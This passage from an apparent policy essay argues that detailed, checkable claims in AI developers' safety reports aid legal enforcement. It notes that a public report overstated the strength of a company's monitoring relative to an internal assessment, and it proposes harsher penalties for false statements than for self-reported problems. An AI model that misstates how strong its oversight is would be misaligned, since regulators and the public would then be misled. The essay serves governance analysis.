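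Finally, specific claims in a written report make the law easier to enforce. A court would struggle to find that "the risk is low" is false, but it could check "We ran this test 400 times on 12 June with the safeguards switched off" against logs, invoices and staff testimony. Even if a regulator checks only one report in ten, a developer that invents such a claim has to worry that someone who knows the truth will expose it. The detail in a standard like STREAM therefore matters for enforcement as well as for science.

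A more serious objection is that a weak report can do harm by reassuring people. Anyone who read only the public version of Anthropic's report would have thought the company's monitoring was stronger than METR did after reading the internal version. Requiring developers to state what their tests can't rule out would reduce that risk, but heavy penalties could undermine the requirement, because a company's lawyers will cut admissions first if each one invites a lawsuit. A safety law should therefore punish false statements and concealment much more severely than problems the developer found and reported itself.
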